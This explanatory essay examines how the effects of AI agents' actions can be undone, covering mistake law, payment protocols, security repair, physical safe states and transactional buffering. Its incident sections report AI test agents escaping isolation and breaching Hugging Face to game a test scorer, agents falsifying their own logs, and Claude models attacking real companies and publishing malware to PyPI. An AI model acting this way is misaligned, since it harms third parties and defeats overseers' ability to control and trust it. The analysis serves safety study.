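2. An individual who makes an error when dealing with someone else's electronic agent can escape its effect if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the error promptly, return or destroy anything received as instructed, and have gained no benefit from it.
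3. In all other cases, the parties' contract and the general law, including the law of mistake, apply.

Suppose a customer types 100 chairs instead of 10 on the wholesaler's website, and the firm's agent accepts the order without showing a confirmation page. If she reports the mistake promptly and returns any chairs that arrive, the second rule releases her from the order. The rule also gives the wholesaler a reason to add a confirmation page. Arizona's version, *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, repeats these conditions almost word for word.

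If the wholesaler's agent orders 1,000 chairs from the factory instead of 100, the second rule does not help the firm, because it covers only errors by individuals. In its comments, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws classes an agent's own error as a "system error", which falls under the first rule or the third. Under the general US law of mistake, a party that alone was mistaken can usually escape a contract only if it did not carry the risk of the mistake. In addition, the other side must have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or enforcement must be unconscionable. A factory that normally receives orders for 100 chairs might have reason to query an order for 1,000, but a supplier that receives €4,800 for an invoice of €4,800 has no reason to query the payment.

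The wording does not settle what happens when a consumer sends her own AI agent to shop. If that agent orders 100 chairs by mistake, the error was arguably not "made by the individual", so she may lose a protection she would have had if she had typed the order herself. She might reply that she made the error by giving her agent an ambiguous instruction, but then she made it in dealing with her own agent, not the seller's.

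The law of mistake also assumes that someone held a false belief. The Singapore Court of Appeal had to apply this law to trading programs in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after the programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine, which ran the trading platform, reversed the trades the next day, and the court held that this broke its contract. To decide whether B2C2 had known of any mistake, the majority looked at what its programmer knew when he wrote the software. This made sense because the software always responded to the same inputs in the same way. This test is harder to apply to a language model, because no programmer wrote its response to a particular invoice.

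Misalignment adds a further difficulty because it can be hard to identify any fact the agent got wrong. An agent that pays every invoice on arrival may have read the amount, recipient and due date correctly. The drafters of the 1999 act foresaw programs that learn from experience and act autonomously, and suggested that courts could interpret "electronic agent" to include them. That interpretation would make the user responsible for what such a program does, but it would not settle when the program's bad judgement counts as an error.

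### Disputes in agent-payment schemes

Payment companies have begun to design schemes for agents. These mostly keep the reversal rules of the underlying payment and add better evidence of what the customer authorised. In the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google published in September 2025, customers approve purchases through digitally signed "mandates". If the customer is present, she signs a list of the exact goods and their price. If she is away, the agent relies on conditions she signed earlier, such as a maximum price. In a dispute over a card payment, the banks and the card network can compare the purchase with the mandate.

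The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe published the same month, leaves the seller responsible for refunds and disputes, as in an ordinary online sale. The agent pays with a token that works only for one seller and up to a set amount. These restrictions limit the possible loss before the payment goes out, and the usual chargeback rules apply afterwards.

Coinbase's x402, another scheme from 2025, lets an agent pay for a web service directly, typically in dollar-linked tokens on a blockchain. It offers no chargeback, so a buyer who receives nothing has to ask the seller for a refund. Sellers may prefer this because buyers cannot dispute a payment months later. For payments of a fraction of a cent, a dispute process would also cost far more than the payment.

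A signed mandate may help the seller more than the customer when an agent has used poor judgement. Suppose the wholesaler had signed a mandate to pay this supplier's invoices up to €5,000. The mandate would have proved that the agent was authorised to send the €4,800, and the wholesaler would probably have lost a chargeback claim. A mandate limited to undisputed invoices would have matched the wholesaler's wishes better, but neither the bank nor the card network could have checked whether an invoice was disputed, because the dispute was recorded only in the wholesaler's correspondence.

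## Intrusions, leaked data and released code

The wholesaler may eventually recover its €4,800, and any equal sum from the supplier would replace what it lost. Suppose the agent had also sent the supplier the wholesaler's correspondence about the disputed invoice, including a lawyer's opinion that the wholesaler would probably lose in court. The supplier could delete the email, but it would still know the lawyer's opinion.

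Computer security traditionally distinguishes three kinds of damage. A system loses availability when people cannot use it, integrity when someone alters its data or programs without permission, and confidentiality when someone reads information they should not. One intrusion can cause all three losses, but they differ considerably in how fully they can be repaired.

### Lost availability

Suppose the agent sends the wholesaler's order system so many requests that the system stops responding for a morning. Staff can restart it. If the agent has also deleted the order database, they can restore last night's backup, unless the agent could reach the backup too, as the agent at PocketOS could. Even after the system is restored, the firm may lose the customers who ordered elsewhere that morning.

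A service can be running again while the cause of the failure remains. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes how, late on 4 July, the company's own test agents overloaded an internal server that supplied them with software packages. Staff had a rebuilt server running early on 6 July, with fixes for the weakness the agents had used to take control of the old one. On 8 July agents got past the new server and reached the internet through a different, previously unknown weakness.

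### Lost integrity

Suppose the agent replaces the bank details of 12 of the wholesaler's 900 suppliers over three weeks. To repair this, the firm needs to know which records changed and have a correct copy of each. Last night's backup contains the wrong details too. A month-old backup has the right ones, but restoring all of it would erase every genuine change suppliers have reported since. With a reliable log of the agent's edits, the firm can copy just the 12 records from the old backup. Otherwise someone has to phone all 900 suppliers, which takes 75 hours at five minutes a call.

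The log may be wrong. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research studied about 1,300 transcripts of OpenAI's test agents for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had falsified some passages, for instance by making it look as if it had run a different command. All the falsification they saw was small in scale. But someone using such a transcript to list what needs repair could miss a change, so it is safer to keep a second log that the agent cannot write to.

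If no log is good enough, the usual remedy is to discard the whole system and rebuild it from a source the intruder never reached. This also removes changes nobody has found. It takes more work than correcting 12 records, and it is possible only if such a source exists.

### Lost confidentiality

Now suppose the agent puts a spreadsheet on a public web page for an hour. It lists 600 customers' addresses and the wholesaler's password for a delivery company's website. The wholesaler deletes the page and changes the password, so the old one no longer works, but the customers can hardly change their addresses. The wholesaler also can't undo what happened during that hour. Someone may have copied the list or used the password to open a second account, which stays open after the password changes.

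Replacing passwords and keys, which security staff call rotation, only limits later harm. It also has to cover the right secrets. A signing key, for example, lets its holder issue new passes that a system accepts as genuine. Cancelling stolen passes achieves little while an intruder still has the signing key, because the intruder can issue more.

The firm can ask people who have the spreadsheet to delete it, and some will. As with stolen weights, this works only when the firm knows who has a copy and they are willing to delete it, and one unknown copy is enough to spread the list again.

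### Code that others have installed

Programmers usually install some packages of ready-made code from public registries such as PyPI, the main one for Python. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes malicious releases of two popular packages, litellm and telnyx. These releases ran as soon as someone installed them and sent passwords and keys to a remote server.

A registry can act quickly on what it controls. After attackers used stolen login details to upload two releases of another package, PyPI (2025) removed the releases and cancelled the two access tokens the attackers had created. These steps protect people who have not yet installed the releases. Copies already installed remain until the machines' owners delete them, and some owners may have built the code into their own products.

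If 200 firms install a bad release and 190 remove it within a week, ten are still running it, and the publisher may be unable to find out which ones. If the code copied passwords during installation, removing it does not recover them, so each of the other 190 firms still has to work out what the code could read and replace all of it.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could find and exploit software weaknesses, and it had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards.

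The agents were supposed to work in isolation. According to METR, about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could get passing scores on tasks that were often impossible. In its summary, OpenAI calls the models' actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

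#### What the agents reached

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for databases, cloud services, the company's private network and its messaging system, along with dozens of keys to other firms' services. They also copied private data and put some of it in public repositories.

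The agents destroyed very little, and the main loss was of confidentiality. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions failed. A Hugging Face employee told her publication that every destructive cloud command ran only in a mode that simulates the result. The agents altered one private code repository and proposed the change for adoption, but the proposal was closed and its branch deleted before any of it reached users.

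Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The company had also checked its published software and found it clean, but was still assessing whether the agents had reached customers' data. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports the later finding that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the tests, and had read no customer records except technical data about search queries.

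#### When each company knew

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, so it took at most about two days to discover the intrusion, long enough for the secrets to spread. A production server first disclosed its credentials at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, and by 05:04 they were on the message board, where hundreds of agents could pick them up. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

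Hugging Face then had to establish what the agents had touched. It began analysing more than 17,000 logged events with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Its response time depended partly on finding a suitable model during the emergency, and the company now advises others to have one ready beforehand.

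OpenAI did not learn of its own role until 20 July, nine days after the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. On 17 July it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own servers, which at first seemed unrelated to the intrusion. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

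On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the same server. The tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some could have triggered an earlier response.

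#### What OpenAI stopped and what it had to rebuild

By 23 July OpenAI had shut down the research model's whole family and locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down another checkpoint from the family that it had overlooked. These steps came at least ten days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, so they played no part in ending that intrusion.

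The agents also left behind material that another model could use. On 13 July they stole the package server's signing key, and some of the stolen material stayed in server storage that anyone on the system could read. On 19 July agents running on a different internal model found it and regained administrator control. Withdrawing the first model on 14 July would not have prevented this, because the key would still have been there. On 9 July agents had also obtained other passes that were valid for a year, which is longer than most models stay in service.

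Early on 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. The company then began rebuilding the affected servers, database and storage. The rebuild also dealt with tampering on the package server, where the agents had got their own program stored under the name of a trusted one. A machine requesting the trusted program could have received the agents' program instead, but OpenAI found no evidence that any machine had run it.

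| What stopping the model achieved | What needed separate repair |
|---|---|
| It prevented further runs by the research model and its derivatives | Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the exposed credentials |
| It kept OpenAI's researchers from using the weights | OpenAI deleted the agents' accounts and rebuilt its own servers and storage |
| It did not disable keys that the agents had already copied | Whoever issued each key had to cancel or replace it |
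| It did not recall private code or data | OpenAI and Hugging Face could delete the copies they found, but not those that strangers had made |

#### What remains uncertain

*Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, by the security firm HiddenLayer, draws on more than 500 files that the agents had left in public repositories, where strangers could certainly have copied them. The agents had encrypted some of what they uploaded, which limits what a casual visitor could have read. Hugging Face can make any key in such files useless by replacing it, and it advised all its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. It can also rewrite its private source code, but it cannot make the old version secret again.

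A finding of "no evidence" also depends on the quality of the records behind it. METR warns that its data missed a small fraction of the relevant activity and that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. It did not examine OpenAI's repairs or check the claims in OpenAI's report. Parts of the public account have already changed. Dubach notes that Hugging Face softened an earlier statement linking the datasets to the test's answer keys. Hugging Face also corrected its account of the cloud company Modal to make clear that Modal's own systems had not been breached. The intruding agents had used a Modal customer's program as a base.

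Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew who was behind it. After OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The FBI declined to comment to Forlini. Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the US law against computer intrusion. A prosecution might deter other companies from running such tests carelessly, but it would not make the leaked code private again.

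### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations in all. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes the incidents.

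The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the exercises.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of the company's live data. In another exercise, an internal research model broke into a different company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

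Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, assuming that a fictional company's computers would install it. PyPI's automatic checks removed the package after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent some of the company's credentials to a place the model had set up, and the model used them to enter more of the company's systems.

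Discovery took an hour, compared with weeks at the Medicare portal. That was still too long, because the code ran on installation and could copy a password within seconds. Removing the package from PyPI protected everyone who might have installed it later, but it did not clean the 15 systems or cancel the security company's credentials.

Owners also have to know they have a problem before they can clean up. Corgea, a security firm, noted soon after the disclosure that Anthropic had not published the package's name. Outside researchers had proposed a likely candidate, but an owner could not be sure it was the right one. Some of the 15 may have been disposable test machines, like those many malware scanners use, that no longer exist and so don't need cleaning. Anthropic describes only the security company's scanner in any detail.

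The earliest incidents date from April, so at least 84 days passed before Anthropic began its review on 23 July. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, identified the three incidents the next, and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything. It was still trying to contact the third when it published its account.

| What stopping the tests achieved | What needed separate repair |
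|---|---|
| It prevented new runs in the faulty environment | Anthropic and Irregular had to correct the environment before testing again |
| It had no effect on the package, which PyPI had already removed | The owners of the 15 systems had to find and delete any remaining copies |
| It did not cancel stolen credentials | The affected organisations had to replace them and check what the models had done with them |
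| It did not undo access to the several hundred database rows | The company could warn the people concerned, if the rows were about people, and Anthropic could delete its copies |

These findings come from Anthropic, which was still discussing an independent review with METR when it published them. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) lists the company's later measures, including a temporary halt in training, stronger security and organisational changes.

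Replacing the models with earlier ones would have been a poor remedy. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and an older checkpoint in the same exercise would have had the same open connection to the internet. It might also have behaved worse. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, recognised in all four of its runs that the target company was real and kept attacking it. The newest was the only one that stopped when it realised this, though even it went further than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

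## Physical actions

Hugging Face could rebuild its compromised servers because one clean copy of a program works as well as another. A physical object can't be restored from a copy. Suppose the wholesaler also has a workshop, and its agent sets a saw to cut an oak tabletop to 80 centimetres instead of 180. The firm can compensate for the mistake by buying another board at a modest price. If the saw cuts off a worker's finger, surgery and an insurance payment will help, but the hand may never work as it did. If the worker dies, the firm can pay the family, but nothing it does can benefit the worker.

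### Safe states

When a machine develops a fault, engineers try to bring it to a safe state, one in which it can remain without unreasonable risk. A saw is usually safe once it is off. A stationary car is safe in a parking bay, but it may cause a crash in the fast lane of a motorway or block an ambulance in a narrow street.

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, ranked their malfunctions in five levels, according to its report to California's Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). After a trivial fault, a taxi finished its shift. After a more serious one, it pulled over. It stopped quickly in its own lane only if the main driving system failed completely. Even a stop can cause an accident, and Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* warns that unexpected braking may lead a vehicle close behind to hit the taxi.

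The industry calls the stopped position a "minimal risk condition". *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the term requires only a stable stop, and that the risk may not be minimal.

In a chemical plant, switching everything off can be the most dangerous choice. An exothermic reaction releases heat, and heat speeds up most reactions, so a batch that gets too hot reacts faster and gets hotter still. Suppose a 100-litre reactor produces 4 kilowatts of heat at 50 °C, and twice as much for every further 10 degrees. Cooling water at 20 °C removes 0.2 kilowatts for each degree by which the batch is hotter than the water. (The figures are invented.)

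| Temperature of the batch | Heat produced | Heat removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 °C | 4 kW | 6 kW |
| 60 °C | 8 kW | 8 kW |
| 70 °C | 16 kW | 10 kW |

Below 60 °C, the cooling removes more heat than the reaction produces, and the temperature falls. Above 60 °C, the point of no return for the cooling system, the batch keeps heating even with the cooling fully on, until the chemicals run out or the vessel bursts.

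If an operator switches everything off at 50 °C, the cooling pump stops too. A batch that stores heat about as well as water will then reach 60 °C in roughly 13 minutes, after which it is too late to restart the pump. This period is the reactor's equivalent of a car's fault-tolerant time interval. In the safe state, the supply of fresh chemicals is closed, but the pump and stirrer keep running. Past 60 °C, the operator needs a stronger measure, such as flooding the batch with a liquid that stops the reaction but ruins the batch. In 2007, a reactor at T2 Laboratories in Florida exploded after its cooling failed, killing four people.

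Model rollback can therefore cause an accident. If an agent is adjusting the cooling when its developer withdraws the model, something else has to keep the pump running. The developer cannot tell from its own servers which customers are in the middle of such a batch. The plant's owner needs a conventional controller that takes over whenever the agent's commands stop arriving.

### The Cruise collision

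At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman crossing a San Francisco street against a red signal stopped in the left lane because oncoming traffic blocked her path. A Nissan hit her and threw her in front of an empty Cruise taxi in the next lane, and the taxi hit her too. The Nissan's driver later fled. The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the sequence for Cruise, measuring time from the taxi's impact.

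| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software orders it to brake and steer |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again, with her underneath |
| 5.8 | Its software registers uneven wheel rotation and orders a stop |
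| 8.8 | It comes to its final stop |

After the first stop, the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Cruise had programmed its taxis to stay where they were after some collisions and to move out of traffic after others, depending partly on which side of the taxi was involved. Just before the impact, the taxi's laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, and the software wrongly concluded that she was beside the taxi rather than in front of it. The taxi therefore moved toward the edge of the road, as programmed for a side collision, instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal collision would have triggered.

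The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software did not treat the position as a proper place to stop. Exponent found no broken hardware or malfunctioning software. The taxi carried out its instructions using an incorrect assessment of what had happened.

Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. Koopman replies that the taxi could have avoided her if it had started braking as soon as she landed in its lane, and Exponent's calculation supports this, though only just. The dragging is less disputed. Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

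Remote assistants in Arizona connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again. Koopman argues that a brief wait for the assistants would have been justified even if it held up traffic. He suggests that public criticism of earlier robotaxis for stopping and blocking streets may have encouraged a design that cleared the road quickly. A blocked lane delays other drivers but reopens once the taxi moves, so risking one is much better than moving when the software cannot tell where an injured person is.

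When the taxi made its final stop, a tyre was resting on the woman's leg, so even staying still had become harmful. But moving could have injured her further. Emergency crews arrived about eight minutes after the collision and asked the remote assistants to keep the taxi in place until they had freed her. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

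### The recall

California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and two days later the company paused its driverless service everywhere. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), submitted on 2 November, covers 950 units of its driving software. Cruise had written an update that would have kept the taxi stationary on 2 October, and had installed it on the test cars that still drove with a human supervisor. The company promised to update the driverless fleet before returning it to service.

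NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, closed its investigation in January 2025. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) noted that Cruise had ceased business and that none of its driving software was in use on public roads. Removing the faulty software did not undo the woman's injuries.

Returning to the previous release would probably not have removed the fault, because the recall covers software produced from October 2021 to October 2023. More testing on the road might not have revealed it either. Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles in total. If such collisions happen independently at the estimated rate, the chance of at least one in five million miles is 5 to 39 per cent.

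### Agents in the laboratory

Cruise's software only drove cars, but general-purpose agents like the wholesaler's now control physical equipment too, mostly in laboratories. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review, counts laboratory use among the clearest demonstrations that such agents can affect the physical world, but finds no evidence of an agent that can work unattended as a general scientist.

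One of the largest examples is a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports a 40 per cent reduction in the cost of making a protein. According to the trade magazine R&D World, GPT-5 designed 36,000 experiments over six months and sent the designs to Ginkgo's automated equipment, which measured out the liquids, incubated them and returned the results. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, cautions that the AI was not responsible for all the gains.

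An agent in a physics laboratory had more freedom and more explicit limits. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes an experiment that holds charged atoms in place with electric fields. The agent writes its own control programs instead of choosing from ready-made routines, so a mistake could damage the apparatus. It therefore needs a token, a kind of electronic permit, before it can run a program on the real equipment. There are two ways to get one:

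1. The system runs the program in an isolated simulation of the hardware and checks every operation against preset limits for each device. If the program passes, the system issues the token automatically.
2. For sensitive actions, a human operator has to issue the token.

The agent still needed human guidance, mainly because it failed to recognise when to change its approach. Limits on each device do not help with this, since an agent can pursue a bad idea through hundreds of individually harmless operations. In this laboratory, the likely result is wasted time.

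Other laboratories require human approval at different points. In *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026), an agent that runs on Claude models can read a device's state freely but needs a user's explicit approval to change anything. The agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) chooses its own measurements within limits that people have approved for a whole series of experiments, and the laboratory's own software keeps control of the instruments. The second arrangement lets the agent work through the night, but people must approve the limits before they know which measurements it will choose. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for such laboratories, notes that traditional safety rules assume a person is present and able to intervene.

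These checks depend on software. A physical interlock is a device that blocks a dangerous action regardless of the software's commands, like the switch that turns off a microwave oven when someone opens the door. It works the same way whether or not the model is misaligned. But its designer has to choose the right safe state, because an interlock that cuts all power to the reactor also stops the cooling pump.

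### Rehearsals and hold points

Simulation works best for actions that follow well-understood physical rules. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a virtual laboratory that checks each experiment before the real equipment runs it. The check covers container volumes, the clearance around moving parts, the maximum shaking speed and which chemicals are safe to combine.

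NASA used a similar rehearsal when Claude planned two drives for the Perseverance rover on Mars in December 2025. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, NASA reports. The rover then drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres two days later. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the engineers had made minor changes to the route. In one place, ground-level images that Claude had not seen gave a clearer view of sand ripples beside a narrow corridor.

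A simulation can miss a hazard that its description of the terrain leaves out. This is a serious limitation on Mars, where nobody can tow a stuck rover. The earlier rover Spirit sank into soft soil in 2009, and NASA eventually gave up trying to free it, according to R&D World.

A small trial can reveal problems that a simulation misses, because it uses real materials, but it can also mislead. A 100-millilitre flask has ten times as much surface per litre of contents as a 100-litre reactor of the same shape, so it loses heat much more easily. A reaction that stays cool in the flask may therefore overheat uncontrollably in the reactor.

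A hold point is a step at which work stops until a named person approves the next one. Builders often set one just before they pour concrete, so an inspector can check the steel bars while they are still visible. Once the concrete has set, correcting the bars means breaking it. A hold point has to come before the point of no return, at a stage where waiting is safe. For the reactor, a good hold point is before the operator adds the chemical that starts the reaction, while the vessel is still cold. If the vessel is already at 55 °C and the pump is failing, waiting for approval would use up the few minutes that remain.

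### Releasing a living organism

An organism that can reproduce may spread long after its release, and people may be unable to recapture its descendants. In 1935, scientists released about 2,400 cane toads in Queensland to eat beetles damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles, and by common estimates Australia now has about 200 million cane toads.

Rehearsing the release of an organism offers limited protection. A simulation of the ecosystem depends on guesses about what the organism will eat, what will eat it and how it will evolve. Researchers can start in a sealed laboratory and move on to cages, stopping for review before each step, but a cage leaves out much of the outside world. A small first release does not reliably limit the effects either. If a population doubles every generation, releasing ten animals instead of 10,000 delays the same outcome by only about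 ten generations, though a group of ten is more likely to die out by chance.

The risk is much lower if the organism cannot reproduce. Some pest control programmes release sterilised male insects, which mate without producing viable offspring and soon die. GPT-5's experiments at Ginkgo were also comparatively safe because they used cell-free synthesis, which uses material extracted from cells instead of living cells. A spill would therefore not be expected to multiply.

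## Holding effects back until they are checked

Buffering holds an agent's email until a person or a program has checked it. Without a buffer, the email usually goes out as soon as the agent asks to send it, so nobody has a chance to stop it. Builders can set a hold point before pouring concrete because they know when the pour is due, but an agent's email usually comes with no such notice. Computer scientists worked out the basic method in the 1980s to deal with computer crashes rather than bad decisions made by software.

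### The output commit problem

Suppose a bank's computer approves a withdrawal of €200, a cash machine pays out the notes, and the computer then crashes. It restarts from a state it saved a minute earlier, in which the customer's balance still includes the €200, but the cash machine cannot take back the notes.

The cash machine is a standard example in research on crash recovery. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) treats cash machines, printers and everything else that cannot roll back as a single "outside world process". Before a system sends a message to that process, it must ensure that it can recover the state from which it sends the message, whatever fails later. This is the output commit problem, a term the survey traces to a 1985 paper by Strom and Yemini. The bank solves this by saving a record of the withdrawal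 before the machine pays out. After a crash, the computer can repeat its work from the record and arrive at the right balance.

Saving every message before acting on it would be slow. The method in Strom and Yemini's patent, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system* (1987), lets the computers keep working and delays only what leaves the system. Each message carries a list of the earlier messages on which it depends. In the patent's example, one computer has a result to print that depends on a message sent to another computer and not yet saved to disk. If the other computer crashed before the message was saved, the message would be lost and the printed result might be wrong. The system therefore holds the result until the message is saved, while both computers continue with other work.

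The patent also describes an exception for databases that can cancel unfinished work. The system may send such a database its message early and follow it with a signal to commit or abort. The system needs to wait only when the receiver can't take part in the recovery.

An agent's email and a bank's cash payment need different evidence before release. The survey covers computers that stop when they fail and excludes those that keep running and send wrong messages. Once the record of a withdrawal is safely on disk, the cash machine can pay, even if the withdrawal is unwise. A saved record of the wholesaler's €4,800 payment would not have shown that the firm owed the money. If an agent may be misaligned, the action itself has to be judged before release, and it is much harder to say what evidence that judgement requires.

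### Sagas and compensation in reverse

A database transaction is a group of changes that the database either completes or cancels as a whole. While a transaction runs, it often blocks other users from the records it is changing. This is fine for a few milliseconds, but a transaction that lasted all afternoon would hold up everyone else who needed those records.

In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting such a long task into a series of short transactions, which they called a saga. Each short transaction takes effect immediately, and other people's transactions can run in between. If a later step fails, the system runs compensating transactions to make up for the completed steps.

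Suppose the wholesaler handles an order by reserving forty chairs (*T*₁), charging the customer (*T*₂) and booking a van (*T*₃), but no van is available. The system then refunds the customer (*C*₂) and releases the chairs (*C*₁), so the full sequence is *T*₁, *T*₂, *C*₂, *C*₁. If it released the chairs first and the refund then failed, the customer would have paid for chairs that someone else could buy.

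A saga does not hold any effects back. While the chairs were reserved, the firm's website may have shown them as sold out, and another customer may have ordered elsewhere. A saga also needs a compensating step for everything it does, but no step can undo a customer's reading of an email. A programmer who writes a saga in advance can put the email last, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes and may send the email before it knows whether a van is available.

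Early agent systems extended these ideas. GoEX, proposed in 2024 by researchers led by Shishir Patil, let an agent act first and let a person undo the result after seeing it. If an action couldn't be undone, GoEX limited the damage it could do. STRATUS (2025), from IBM Research and the University of Illinois, repairs faults in cloud computing systems. According to miclchen's blog post *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, it checks after each transaction whether the system's state has improved, and rolls back if it hasn't. It also rejects destructive actions, such as deleting a database, before they run, so the agent has to find a reversible alternative or ask a person.

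### Booking a holiday with Atomix

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines compensation for some actions with a hold on others. In its main example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then sends a confirmation email. Atomix puts a small program called an adapter between the agent and each tool. The adapter specifies what the call may affect, whether its effects are reversible, and how to reverse them.

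1. The agent makes the three reservations. Atomix lets them run at once, since the flight is refundable and the agent can cancel the hotel for a fee. The agent receives the companies' real confirmations.
2. The agent asks to send the email. The adapter keeps it and tells the agent that it is queued.
3. When every call has finished, the program coordinating the agents "seals" the transaction, after which nobody can add anything to it.
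4. Atomix checks whether any earlier work on the same bookings is still unfinished.
5. If everything is in order, Atomix commits. It sends the email and treats the reservations as final.

If the flight reservation fails, Atomix instead discards the email and cancels the other reservations in reverse order.

Step 4 matters when several agents share a booking. Atomix numbers transactions in order and keeps a counter, called a frontier, for each resource, such as the hotel booking. A transaction *T* may commit only if

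frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that *T* has read or may change,

where *e*(*T*) is the transaction's number. Suppose transaction 41 is moving the hotel stay by a day while transaction 42 is preparing an email with the dates. The hotel's frontier can't reach 42 until transaction 41 has finished. If 41 has changed the dates in the meantime, Atomix aborts 42, and the agent has to read the new dates and try again. Without this check, the email might contain the old dates even though every individual call had worked.

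The reservations are still external effects as soon as the agent makes them. The hotel may turn away another guest before the agent cancels. Atomix allows this because most travel companies' systems offer no way to make a reservation that nobody else can see.

### What the Atomix tests measured

Mohammadi and colleagues first tested recovery from faults on τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer service for a simulated shop. They gave each tool call a 30 per cent chance of failing, deliberately much higher than in normal use. A task counted as a clean success only if the agent completed it without leaving duplicate or half-cancelled actions. The agent had clean successes in 17 of 30 tasks (57 per cent) with Atomix, and in between 0 and 7 per cent with most of the alternatives.

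However, checkpoint replay, which restores a saved state and continues from there, succeeded in 16 of 30 tasks. A difference of one task is too small to show that Atomix is better, and the two methods tied in a larger run with 114 tasks. A developer who only needs to recover from faults could reasonably choose either.

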